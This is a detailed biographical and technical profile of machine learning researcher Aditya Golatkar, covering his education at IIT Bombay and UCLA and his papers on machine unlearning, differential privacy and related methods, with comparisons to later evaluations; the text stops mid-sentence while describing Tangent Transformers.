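# Aditya Golatkar: Education, Research on Machine Unlearning and Privacy, and Work at Amazon Web Services

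## Education and first research at UCLA, 2014 to 2019

Aditya Golatkar is a machine learning researcher at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Golatkar is best known for work on machine unlearning, or selective forgetting, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on chosen examples. Golatkar earned a doctorate on the subject at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) under the computer scientist Stefano Soatto. The dissertation, *Unlearning and Privacy in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), includes what Golatkar describes as the first method for selective forgetting in trained deep networks. Later papers cover privacy, copyright, memory in language models and the efficiency of reasoning.

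### From Bombay to Los Angeles

Golatkar studied electrical engineering, with a minor in computer science, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay from 2014 to 2018. Golatkar's home page lists three summer jobs in Mumbai: software development at Indus OS in 2016, quantitative research at the bank Nomura in 2017 and AI research at the Wadhwani Institute for AI in 2018.

Two student papers came out in 2018. The one on breast cancer used fine-tuning, which recurs throughout the later work and means continuing to train a network on a small specialised dataset after it has trained on a large general one. For *Classification of Breast Cancer Histology using Deep Learning*, Golatkar, Anand and Sethi (2018) had only 400 microscope images of stained tissue, a hundred each of normal tissue, benign lesions, in situ carcinoma and invasive carcinoma. That was far too few to train a large image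 classifier from scratch, so they started from Inception-v3, a network already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and gave it a new final stage with four outputs. They trained that stage alone, then trained it further together with the last two blocks of the old network. They cut each image into patches, discarded those with few cell nuclei, and determined the diagnosis by a vote across the predictions for the remaining patches.

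On 100 held-out images, the network chose the correct class out of four 85% of the time and distinguished cancer from non-cancer 93% of the time. An earlier benchmark scored 78% and 83%. The test set was small, so each image changed the accuracy by one percentage point. The network misclassified five of the 50 cancer images as non-cancer.

The other paper, *Sparse Kernel PCA for Outlier Detection* (Das, Golatkar and Awate, 2018), is more mathematical. Kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA) describes a dataset by the main directions in which it varies after a non-linear transformation; points that those directions reconstruct badly count as outliers. Each direction is a weighted sum of all the training points, so the method needs a lot of storage and is slow to query. The paper adds a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. In a test with handwritten zeros as the normal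 class and the other nine digits as outliers, only about 3.35% of the weights remained nonzero, yet the detection score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell only from 0.986 to 0.974. Rudrajit Das and Golatkar shared first authorship. With two other students, they also entered the 2018 iFood challenge, a contest to sort photographs of prepared food into 211 categories, and finished second on the public leaderboard and third on the private one.

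Golatkar came to UCLA for a master's in electrical engineering, curious about a doctorate but, according to the dissertation's acknowledgements, with no plan to do one. At the start of 2019, Golatkar met Soatto through Pratik Chaudhari, a fellow IIT Bombay graduate who had finished a doctorate under Soatto in 2018.

The sources give slightly different dates. The dissertation's vita lists Golatkar as a PhD student in computer science from 2018, while the home page says Golatkar joined Soatto's laboratory, the UCLA Vision Lab, in January 2019. Most likely, the vita counts from Golatkar's arrival at UCLA and includes the master's period in the doctorate. Golatkar's first paper with Soatto, from May 2019, is consistent with this, because it still lists Golatkar under Electrical and Computer Engineering and the two co-authors under Computer Science. The formal move to computer science probably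 came later, but neither the vita nor the home page dates it.

Soatto is a vice president of applied science at AWS and a UCLA professor on leave who still advises students, according to *Alumnus Profile* in ENGenuity, from Caltech's engineering school. The third member of the group was Alessandro Achille, who was then finishing his doctorate in the lab. Soatto had found him on a 2015 recruiting trip to Pisa, where Achille was taking a master's in pure mathematics, according to Amazon Science's *I don't remember a time in my life when I wasn't interested in science*. Achille graduated in 2019 and followed Soatto to AWS AI Labs, on the Caltech campus in Pasadena. Strands Agents, an AWS software project, now lists him as a principal applied scientist. Golatkar recalls that the two began by trying to simulate dreams in neural networks.

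Golatkar's supervisor and closest collaborator both had ties to an Amazon laboratory across the city, and Golatkar's internships were also at Amazon. The first, in 2019, was in Seattle with Amazon Go, the company's cashierless shops. The next three, in 2020, 2021 and 2022, were at AWS AI Labs. Amazon colleagues from those summers, including Avinash Ravichandran and Marzia Polito, became co-authors. Golatkar was still publishing with Achille and Soatto in 2024, after joining the AWS staff, according to ML Anthology, an index of conference papers.

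The first forgetting paper dates from 2019, a year before Golatkar's first summer at AWS AI Labs, so the research topic did not simply come from Amazon. The dissertation also credits US Army and Navy research grants with helping to fund the doctorate. Still, Amazon had an obvious use for the work because customers and data contributors can change their minds. Achille told Amazon Science that the problem was very important for AWS customers.

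### What a training example leaves behind

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with millions of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Given an image x, a classifier with weights w puts out a probability p(y|x) for every possible label y. The loss is a single number for how bad those probabilities are. The most common choice, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p(y|x) over the training examples and their correct labels, so it grows when the network gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient, ∇L(w), is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Training consists of taking a small batch of examples, computing the gradient on that batch, and moving all the weights a short way downhill:

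w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Golatkar's first experiments at UCLA used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with batches of 128 and 200 epochs. Each photograph is used in 200 of the roughly 78,000 training steps, and each of those steps can change almost any of the network's weights. The next batch's gradient is computed from the changed weights, so one photograph alters the contributions of all the others. Subtracting its own 200 contributions after training would leave these indirect effects in place, and no part of the network is affected by that photograph alone.

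The sure remedy is to delete the photograph and retrain the model from scratch. This is a nuisance for a small classifier, but for a language model with billions of weights it takes a great deal of money and computing time, and every new request requires doing it again. Golatkar's dissertation cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, along with Californian and Canadian privacy laws, as entitling people to have their data removed from a model's weights. That is a generous reading of the European text, which gives a right to erase personal data but doesn't mention weights. A cheaper method than retraining would be useful whether or not the law requires such removal.

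Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained network. The training data is divided into a forget set, which contains the examples to remove, and a retain set, which contains the rest. An unlearning method is judged by how hard it is to distinguish its result from a network trained only on the retain set.

One way to check is membership inference, a test used to guess whether a given example was in the training data. It works because networks tend to be overconfident about examples they trained on. If a network gives one photograph of a face a probability of 0.99 and similar photographs 0.8, the first was probably in the training set. After successful unlearning, the test should do no better on the forget set than it would with a network that had never trained on it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a more sensitive test may still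 detect traces of the data.

Differential privacy comes at the same worry from the other end, by limiting the influence of every example during training. Let A be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one example. A is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ, if for every set S of possible results

Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

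The number δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.1 means that adding, removing or swapping one person's example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. The guarantee is much weaker at ε = 3, where the same change can multiply the probability by up to about 20.

Golatkar argues in the dissertation that a network trained this way does not need unlearning, because its weights contain no information about any specific sample. This is strictly true only in the limit of small ε, and the guarantee weakens as more people want their data removed together. Training this way also reduces accuracy, and Golatkar says the condition is often too difficult to enforce in deep learning. Unlearning is a weaker requirement because it protects only the forget set and can begin after ordinary training has finished.

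### *Time Matters*

Golatkar's first paper with Achille and Soatto, *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. It addressed a question left open by Achille's doctoral work on critical periods. In animals, a deficit early in life can do permanent damage that the same deficit would not do later; a child whose misaligned eye goes untreated may never recover full vision in it. Achille, Soatto and Matteo Rovere had found something similar when they fed neural networks poor data early in training. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto asked whether regularisation has a critical period too.

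Regularisation is anything added to training to make a network do better on data outside the training set. The paper tested two kinds. Weight decay adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. Data augmentation adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images. According to textbooks, the penalty works by changing where the loss is lowest. If so, the result should depend on whether the penalty is on when training converges, not on whether it was on earlier. This is correct for simple models such as linear regression.

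It failed for the deep networks. The experiments used two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and All-CNN, and switched regularisation on or off at different epochs of a 200-epoch run:

- Switching it off after about 100 epochs did no harm. With weight decay gone for the second half of training, the error on test images still came out at around 5%.
- Leaving weight decay out for the first 50 epochs and applying it from then on raised the error from 5% to 7%, although the final loss function was the same as in a fully regularised run.
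- Applying weight decay only in a 50-epoch window improved test accuracy by 1.92% when the window opened at the start, by 1.39% when it opened at epoch 25, and by just 0.24% at epoch 50.

The size of the weights changed noticeably after each late switch, so the network was not already stuck, even though its accuracy stayed the same. The pattern also held on a second dataset, with a different learning-rate schedule, and without batch normalisation, a common rescaling step that some researchers had thought was responsible for the benefit of weight decay. The effect of data augmentation, by contrast, was spread over most of training, so the sharp early window is specific to weight decay and does not apply to regularisation in general.

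To see what was going on inside, Golatkar and colleagues measured Fisher information, a quantity that returns in the forgetting papers. It captures how sharply a network's output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Formally it is a matrix,

F = E[∇ log p(y|x) ∇ log p(y|x)ᵀ]

where the gradients are with respect to the weights, and the average runs over inputs x and over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. Its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, gives one number for the whole network. It also approximates the curvature of the loss, and many researchers believed that networks generalise well when they end up in a flat region, where curvature is low.

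Across ResNet-18 networks that all classified their training images perfectly, the correlation between test accuracy and the final Fisher trace, a measure of curvature, was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. The correlation with the peak trace, which came early in training, was 0.92. Weight decay raised the peak and, surprisingly, higher peaks went with better accuracy.

The paper at one point treats that early rise as the cause of good generalisation, but a correlation alone doesn't establish causation. The networks were regularised at different times, and early weight decay might have separately increased the early rise and improved generalisation. Another possible cause, also in the paper, is the effective learning rate η/‖w‖², which goes up when weight decay keeps the weights small. Its average over the first 100 epochs had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with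 0.85 for the last 100.

Work on language models has since favoured that candidate. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), weight decay kept the effective learning rate high early on, but the gain appeared only when the learning rate came down at the end. The run with weight decay finished behind the run without it when that last phase took up a tenth of training, but finished ahead when the phase was three times as long. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) has a result even closer to the 2019 one. In a model with 405 million weights, weight decay during only the first 10% of training lowered the final loss in all three repeated runs, while weight decay throughout raised it.

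The claim that timing matters has held up well, but the critical window depends on the network and the task, and earlier is not always better. In the small transformers of *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), applying weight decay only during the first quarter of training left accuracy on unfamiliar inputs at 0.151, the same as with no weight decay. Applying it throughout training raised accuracy to 0.912, and windows of the same length that started somewhat later gave the full benefit.

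In the dissertation, Golatkar later connected the 2019 paper to unlearning, which the paper itself does not discuss. Golatkar's reasoning is that once a network is past its critical period, the loss around it may be smooth enough for a much simpler linear model to approximate the network, and the effect of removing an example can be calculated for a linear model. Golatkar suggests that pre-training on a large dataset is one way to get a network past that period before fine-tuning. The *Time Matters* experiments did not test this, since they followed networks through a single course of training and never fine-tuned one on a new task.

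## Doctoral papers on making trained networks forget, 2019 to 2021

Golatkar's work on unlearning began a few months after *Time Matters*, with a distinction between hiding information and removing it. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits has ten outputs, and its owner wants it to forget the nines. The owner could easily stop it from ever answering "nine" by deleting that output, but the weights that detect nines would remain, and anyone with a copy of them could probably restore the output with a little training.

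In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), Golatkar, Achille and Soatto aimed to remove information about the data to be forgotten from the network's weights themselves. The paper appeared in 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Three more papers followed by 2021, each fixing a weakness in the one before.

### What counts as forgetting

Golatkar and colleagues use the word scrubbing for altering the weights to destroy information about the forget set, and write it as a function S(w). An observer can then apply a readout function f to the scrubbed weights. This is any measurement that tests what the model still contains, such as its error on the forget set. Training involves chance, so the measurement has a probability distribution and not a single value. With D for the full training set and Dr for the retain set, scrubbing is perfect for that readout when

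KL( P(f(S(w)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w)) | Dr) ) = 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. One distribution comes from training on all the data and then scrubbing, and the other comes from training without the forget set. S₀ may also alter the retrained weights, for instance by adding noise, but it must not depend on the forget set.

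No calculation on a network's weights can make two distributions of weights easier to tell apart than they already were. Keeping the divergence between those distributions small therefore limits what an attacker can learn from any measurement of the weights, including measurements nobody has anticipated. This protects against a white-box observer, who can inspect the weights, and so also against a black-box observer, who sees only inputs and outputs.

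Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the definition and leave a useless model. The quantity to minimise is therefore a sum, which the paper calls the Forgetting Lagrangian:

E[L_Dr(S(w))] + λ · KL( P(S(w) | D) ‖ P(S₀(w) | Dr) )

The first term is the average loss on the retain set after scrubbing. The second measures how much an observer could still learn about the forget set, and λ sets how much accuracy to give up to remove that information.

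### One Newton step, and why it misses

A model with a single weight is enough to show how scrubbing works. Fit one number w to the points 2, 4 and 9 by minimising ½(w − 2)² + ½(w − 4)² + ½(w − 9)². The best value is the mean, w = 5. Now forget the 9. At w = 5, the loss on the two retained points has gradient 3 + 1 = 4. Its Hessian, which is the rate at which the gradient changes, is 2. Newton's method divides the gradient by the Hessian and moves that far downhill:

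w ← w − H⁻¹ ∇L_Dr(w) = 5 − 4/2 = 3

This is the mean of 2 and 4, exactly what retraining would give. The step does not require the retained points. At w = 5 the gradients of all three points sum to zero, so the retained gradient is the gradient of the 9 with its sign reversed. If someone stored the original total Hessian of 3, subtracting 1 for the 9 gives the retained Hessian.

The step is exact because the loss is quadratic, so its Hessian is the same everywhere. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, so its Hessian changes as the weights move. The loss also has many low points, and a small change in the data can lead training to a different one. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes it far too large to compute in full for a network with millions of weights.

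The step is therefore inexact, and its error can leak information. If it ended at 3.1 instead of 3, someone who knew the retained points could guess that a larger one had been removed. Random noise hides this error. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to both results, the divergence between their distributions is 0.1²/(2 × 0.5²) = 0.02, which makes them very hard to tell apart. Leaving w at 5 and relying on noise alone would require a standard deviation of 10 to reach the same divergence, and the fitted number would be useless.

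*Eternal Sunshine* ended up uncomfortably close to that second case. Golatkar and colleagues replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix from *Time Matters* and, to save memory, kept only its diagonal. This proved too crude for a Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept the noise:

S(w) = w + (λσ²)^¼ F^(−¼) n

Here n is standard Gaussian noise, F is the Fisher matrix on the retain set, and σ is the expected size of the error. The less a weight matters to the retained examples, the more noise it gets. A second version, variational forgetting, learned the noise levels by optimisation.

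### Testing for what remains

For the experiments, they pre-trained a small image classifier on 100 classes and fine-tuned it on ten others. One dataset was CIFAR-10. The other, Lacuna-10, has the faces of ten celebrities, and its name comes from the memory-erasing company in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*. They then tried to forget either a whole class or 100 images from one class. These are the average errors for 100 CIFAR-10 images:

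| Network | Error on forget set | Error on retain set | Error on test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained without the forget set (the target) | 19.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Fine-tuned with random labels on the forget set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.8% |
| Class output deleted | 100.0% | 9.9% | 21.0% |
| Fisher noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
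| Variational noise | 6.3% | 8.8% | 20.9% |

The target error on the forget set is that of a network retrained without those images. Such a network still classifies most of them correctly because it has trained on many others of the same class. Fisher noise came closest to this target, but it raised the test error by more than five percentage points and caused errors on the retain set, which the original network had classified perfectly.

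Error rates alone can be misleading. When the task was to forget a whole class, fine-tuning with a negative gradient, which raises the loss on the forget set, produced 100% error on that set, as retraining did. Another measure, relearn time, is the number of epochs of further training a scrubbed network needs before its loss on the forgotten data is low again. It was short for the negative-gradient network, so most of the information must still have been in the weights. It was longer for the two noise methods, closer to the time for a network that had never trained on the class.

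Another test measured the entropy of the network's output probabilities, which is higher when a prediction is less certain. After fine-tuning with random labels, the network was close to guessing on the forgotten images, whereas a network retrained without them is only somewhat less confident on them than on its training data. An attacker could therefore identify the forgotten images by their unusually high entropy. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, a term for drawing attention to something by trying to suppress it.

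Unlike the baselines, the noise methods also give an upper bound on the remaining information, but it is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images, the bound averaged about 33,000 nats with Fisher noise (a nat is about 1.4 bits), while whether one particular image was in the training set is at most 0.7 nats of information. The evidence that the method worked on deep networks comes from the readouts.

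### Moving the weights before adding noise

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto restored the missing step in *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), presented at ECCV, another computer vision conference. They attributed the accuracy loss to the large distance between the original and retrained weights, because noise large enough to cover that distance also destroys information about the retain set.

An ordinary Newton step would not do. Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, so the weights can move in many directions without changing any output on the training data. The Hessian is zero along those directions and has no inverse. To get round this, the paper uses a linearised model, an approximation whose output depends linearly on changes to the pre-trained weights w₀:

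f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (w − w₀)

Fine-tuning does not usually move the weights far, so the approximation has a chance of being good. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix that records how strongly training on one example changes the linearised output on another. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients. With this matrix and a squared loss, there is a formula for where training ends up. Golatkar and colleagues could therefore calculate the end point with the forget set and the end point without it, and move the weights by the difference:

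h(w) = w + P ∇f₀(Df)ᵀ M V

The formula starts from the gradients of the forget set Df. The matrix P removes every component in the span of the retained examples' gradients, so in the linear approximation the step does not change any output on the retain set. M and V set how far to move in each remaining direction. The calculated end points differed slightly from those that real training reached, so the method includes a geometric correction and then adds Fisher-shaped noise to cover the remaining error.

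The paper also gives a separate bound for black-box observers, such as customers who can send images to a web service but never see the weights. For a set of queries x, its main term is

Δfᵀ Σₓ⁻¹ Δf

where Δf is the difference between the outputs of the scrubbed and retrained networks, and Σₓ describes how much the noise makes the outputs vary. The white-box bound has the same form but compares weights, so it has millions of dimensions. The black-box bound has only as many as the queries produce, and it can stay small even when the weights are far apart, provided the outputs agree. In the experiments it was orders of magnitude lower at the same accuracy. Queries with images from the forget set revealed more than queries with other images, and Golatkar and colleagues left open whether unlimited queries would reveal as much as the weights do.

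The new method beat Fisher noise on all the readouts. It forgot with much less loss of accuracy on the retain and test sets, and a membership inference attack did about as well against it as against a retrained network. But the training sets had only 500 images, of which 25 were to be forgotten. The method needs a kernel whose size grows with the square of the product of the number of examples and the number of classes. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, the kernel would have 250 billion entries and take up about a terabyte in single precision. The paper says the method was not ready for production.

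### Training the linear model itself

A more fundamental problem than the computation it required was that the tangent-kernel step is correct for a linear model, but the network it corrects is nonlinear. One solution is to fine-tune the linearised model and use it as the classifier, which avoids the error of approximating the network afterwards. In his dissertation, Golatkar presents the next paper as the way to do this.

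Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020), in *LQF*, had to make linearised models accurate enough to be worth using. (The name stands for linear quadratic fine-tuning.) Across ten image datasets, an earlier linearisation had a median test error 47% higher than ordinary fine-tuning. That was not much better than training only the network's last layer, at 71%. LQF brought the figure down to 12%. These are relative increases, so an error of 10% would become 11.2%. Three changes did it:

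- **Squared loss instead of cross-entropy.** The linear part of the output is a sum over tens of millions of weights and easily grows so large that cross-entropy training becomes unstable. Squared loss keeps it near its target and also makes the problem quadratic, as in the example with three points. This change helped most.
- **K-FAC**, a compact approximation of the Hessian that rescales each training step. The loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Ordinary training drifts towards regions where the imbalance is smaller, but a linearised model keeps the curvature it started with.
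- **Leaky ReLU.** The usual ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, and its gradient there is zero too. A linearised model uses only the gradients at the starting point, so a unit that starts at zero may never learn. The leaky version lets a small negative signal through.

LQF did much worse on some datasets than its median result suggests. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, its error was 14.5%, against 14.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, but on aircraft models it was 34.5% against 14.5%, and on car models 27.1% against 9.6%. Linearisation works when the new task is close to what the network has already learned, and telling car models apart is very different from classifying the general photographs in ImageNet. With few training images per class, however, LQF usually did better than ordinary fine-tuning.

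Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, then built the linear model into a forgetting method. Both this paper and *LQF* list all their authors at AWS, where Golatkar was an intern that year, and both appeared at CVPR in 2021. The new idea is to set aside core data, meaning training data that will never have to be forgotten, such as a public image collection. The model has two sets of weights:

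f(x) = f_c(x) + ∇f_c(x) · w_u

The core network f_c trains on core data as usual. The model is linear in the user weights w_u, which are trained on the user data with a squared loss. To forget all the user data, the owner sets w_u to zero. To forget part of it, the owner takes a Newton step, which is now exact rather than approximate.

The Hessian is still too large to store, so the method finds the step v by minimising ½vᵀHv − gᵀv, where g is the gradient on the retain set. In the example with three points, this expression is v² − 4v, which is lowest at v = 2, the same step as before. Minimising in small batches leaves a slight error, so the method still adds noise but relies on it much less.

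The tests used ResNet-50, a much larger network, on six image datasets, and removed 10% of the training data in ten successive requests. The resulting network closely matched a retrained one on the readouts, while the network produced with Fisher noise did not. Each request needed two to three passes over the data, compared with 50 for retraining, a speed-up of 16 to 25 times. The appendix lists four passes for three of the six datasets, which lowers the speed-up for those to 12.5 times.

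Golatkar and colleagues claim that this forgetting costs no accuracy, which seems somewhat generous given their experiments. When they compared accuracy with ordinary networks, they treated 30% of the aircraft and bird images as core data, assuming that nobody would ever ask to have those images removed. They also trained the models for the forgetting tests with 50 to 100 times more weight decay than the models in the accuracy comparison. Stronger weight decay makes forgetting easier, but they note that too much of it reduces accuracy. In their conclusion, which is more careful than their abstract, they write that efficient removal from an ordinary, non-linear deep network remained unsolved.

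### How the methods have fared since

Other researchers have mostly tested the methods from the two 2020 conference papers, and they disagree about the tangent-kernel method. *Fast-NTK* (2023), which tries to reduce the computation that method needs, describes the original's performance as state of the art but notes concerns about numerical instability and scale. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, found that the tangent-kernel method forgot poorly. They also found that Fisher forgetting, which is meant to avoid retraining, took longer than retraining.

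In one test, Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels on 100 images from two classes, then used each method to make the network forget those images. Before unlearning, the network confused the two classes on an average of 92 test images. Retraining reduced this to 18, their own method, SCRUB, to 20, the tangent-kernel method to 52 and Fisher noise only to 79. The test puts the last two, which are Golatkar's methods, at a disadvantage because they assume a small forget set, and the swapped images were a fifth of the training set. The test is still fair, because real requests may not be small either.

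They did not run the mixed-privacy method, but they object to its premise that a large dataset will be safe from deletion requests. In healthcare, for instance, there may be no such dataset. The objection seems right for medical records, but less of a problem where the core data is a public collection.

Kurmanji and colleagues also report two objections to the definition of forgetting. The first is that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce almost the same weights, so having the weights of a retrained network doesn't prove that a model has forgotten anything. The second is that retraining with different settings gives different weights, so a model could forget properly without matching any particular retrained one. The first objection is a problem for auditing a finished model, but less so for Golatkar's definition, which compares what two whole procedures produce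 rather than two sets of weights. The second is harder to answer, because someone has to choose the reference procedure.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative recent comparison. On a small five-class version of CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 94.8% after retraining, 95.4% with the tangent-kernel method and 88.8% with Fisher noise, which again reduced accuracy, as it had in 2019. By the usual measures, the tangent-kernel method nearly succeeded, since its network's error on the forget set was also close to that of a retrained network (7.0% compared with 8.3%).

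Hsu and colleagues then checked slightly altered copies of the forgotten images. The tangent-kernel network classified these correctly more often than a retrained network did, which suggests that traces of the originals remained. They attribute this to the linear approximation, but they trained their networks from scratch, and Golatkar's methods rely on pre-training to keep the weights close to where they started. *Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (2025) reports a worse figure for Fisher noise, 39% accuracy on data the network should have forgotten, but its setting withholds much of the real data the method needs, so the result is weak evidence of how the method normally performs.

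Newer methods have the same problem. Hsu and colleagues tested an improved form of the negative-gradient baseline from *Eternal Sunshine* on the full CIFAR-10. It came close to retraining on accuracy and membership inference. Relearn time still revealed a difference that error rates missed, since the network relearned the forget set in one epoch and a retrained network took about 17.

The evidence in this comparison is indirect for language models, since Hsu and colleagues measured only image classifiers. They see a parallel in language models that relearn supposedly forgotten material or still produce it when users get around the models' restrictions. The gap is harder to measure in language models because requests to make a generative model forget often concern a concept rather than a list of training examples, and it is much less clear what the retain set would be.

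## Privacy, the dissertation and data protection at AWS, 2022 to 2024

The mixed-privacy method of 2020 relied on core data that nobody would ask to remove. Golatkar's next paper applied the same idea to differential privacy. Golatkar, the first of its six authors, wrote it during an Amazon internship. The other five were Achille, Soatto, Yu-Xiang Wang of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth of the University of Pennsylvania. Wang, Kearns and Roth also worked at AWS. Roth had co-written a standard textbook on differential privacy.

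### AdaMix: private training with a little public data

Private training modifies each step of ordinary training by shortening any example's gradient that is longer than a threshold τ (clipping) and adding random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. No single example can then move the sum by more than τ, and the noise hides a movement of that size. This lowers accuracy, partly because the unusual images that are hardest to hide are also needed to train a classifier on rare cases.

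Researchers had recently fine-tuned language models privately with only a modest loss in performance, but had not achieved this with image classifiers. In *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision*, Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2022) attributed this difference to the models' outputs. A language model predicts text whatever the task, so its earlier training carries over, but an image classifier needs a new last layer for each new set of labels and has to learn it from the private data.

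Their method, AdaMix, assumes that the owner also has a few public images with the same labels. The experiments used two or five per class, less than a tenth of the number of private images. AdaMix trains only the last layer, first on the public images without noise, then on the public and private images together. At every step it sets the threshold τ to the 90th percentile of the public gradients' lengths, so τ adjusts as the gradients change. It also finds the main directions of the public gradient and keeps only the part of each private gradient that lies along them, so it adds noise in fewer dimensions.

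A bound in the paper, for a simplified version of AdaMix, shows why the starting point matters. After long training, the extra loss due to privacy is at most

√d · τ · ‖w* − w_ref‖ / (N √(2ρ))

Here d is the number of weights, N is the number of training examples, and ρ is a privacy parameter that grows with ε. ‖w* − w_ref‖ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and training on public images first shortens it.

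Across six datasets, private training without this help raised the error by an average of 311% over non-private training at ε = 1, and by 167% at ε = 3. AdaMix reduced those increases to 92% and 68%. On MIT-67, a set of indoor scenes, the error at ε = 3 was 33.0% with AdaMix, 43.0% with fully private training and 25.2% with non-private training.

Most of the improvement at ε = 1 came from the public images. A classifier trained on them alone had an average error increase of about 102%, and adding the private images lowered this by only another ten points. The private images contributed more at ε = 3, where the guarantee is weaker. Golatkar and colleagues write that public data alone always beat fully private training, but their results show this for all six datasets only at ε = 1, and for three of them at ε = 3.

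Initialisation helped most. Projection helped least, and one likely reason is that it kept 2,000 of the features' 2,048 dimensions. Like mixed-privacy forgetting, AdaMix needs public images with the right labels, which some owners don't have. The paper's partial solution is to start from the class names, using CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. This worked better than starting from zero but not as well as using a few public images.

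### The dissertation

Golatkar completed the dissertation in 2023. Soatto chaired the committee, whose other members were Quanquan Gu, Cho-Jui Hsieh, Guido Montúfar and Lieven Vandenberghe. The dissertation's central argument is that a trained network can forget chosen examples without retraining, and that this gets easier as the model becomes more linear and as more of its training data is exempt from removal.

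Six papers make up the dissertation's main chapters, though not in order of publication. The two scrubbing papers come first, followed by *Time Matters*, LQF, mixed-privacy forgetting and AdaMix. Golatkar followed nearly the same sequence, from scrubbing to AdaMix, in *Selective Forgetting and Mixed Privacy in Deep Networks*, a talk for a joint seminar of UCLA and the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences. The talk is undated, but its contents and Golatkar's UCLA affiliation suggest 2022 or 2023.

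The last chapter lists open questions for future work, including how many parts to split a training set into, which examples to group together, and how to combine the resulting models for generation rather than classification. It also proposes linearising large generative models, adding separately trained linear models together, and using split training to protect copyright. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 took up these ideas. The chapter also proposes two harder projects, removing data from non-linear networks without Newton-style steps and tightening the information bounds.

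Golatkar most likely joined the AWS staff between completing the dissertation in 2023 and March 2024. The dissertation lists Golatkar as a PhD student whose last internship was in 2022. In it, Golatkar expresses a hope to work with Soatto and Achille in the near future. By March 2024, a paper listed Golatkar under AWS AI Labs alone, without the internship note found in earlier papers. The papers do not give a job title.

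### SAFE: splitting the data before training

Compartmentalisation trains separate parts of a model on separate portions of the data, called shards, so that examples from different shards don't mix in the same weights. The owner can then remove a shard by deleting the part trained on it. In SISA, an earlier method by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, each shard has its own model and the system combines their predictions. To forget one example, the owner retrains only the model for that example's shard. With 256 shards, this takes about 1/256 of the work of retraining every model, but each model learns from very little data.

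*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) lets shards share some of their data. Golatkar, then an intern, was fourth of six authors. SAFE treats the shards as points in a graph, where an arrow from A to B means A's part of the model also trains on B's data. If someone withdraws an image from B, the owner has to retrain B's part and the part of every shard with an arrow to B.

The layout of the arrows determines how many images must be processed again. Suppose each shard holds 100 images and has arrows to four others. If the arrows are random, the number of images to process again grows with the square of the number of arrows per shard, to about 1,600. If the shards form closed groups of four that share everything, it is 400. SAFE therefore uses closed groups and fills each one with many images from a few classes instead of a few images from every class. The parts are small adapters attached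 to one frozen image network, and hundreds of them can train together in under ten minutes on a single GPU.

SAFE also blends in a much simpler classifier, which stores the average features of each class and picks the class whose average is closest. Forgetting an image then takes one subtraction. These are the average accuracies over seven datasets:

| Method | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
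|---|---|---|---|
| SISA | 81.4% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| SISA with class averages | 81.4% | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| SAFE | 82.8% | 79.4% | 77.6% |

One model trained on all the data scored 85.0%. The paper emphasises SAFE's 14-point lead over SISA at 256 shards, but adding class averages to SISA narrows the gap by more than ten points. Class averages alone scored 77.0%, almost as much as SAFE with 256 shards, and they allow instant removal of data. The case for SAFE is stronger with 8 or 64 shards, where it does clearly better than class averages alone. Amazon Science's *A quick guide to Amazon's papers at ICCV 2023* (2023) lists SAFE as the company's only machine unlearning paper at ICCV, a large computer vision conference, that year.

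### Tangent Transformers: forgetting by subtraction

SAFE has to keep many adapters and combine their outputs, whereas linear models can be merged into one. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (Liu, Golatkar and Soatto, 2023) extended the linearised models of LQF to transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many image classifiers. Golatkar shared first authorship with Tian Yu Liu, a labmate at UCLA.

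Training on shard i gives a change Δwᵢ to the pre-trained weights. With N shards, the merged model is

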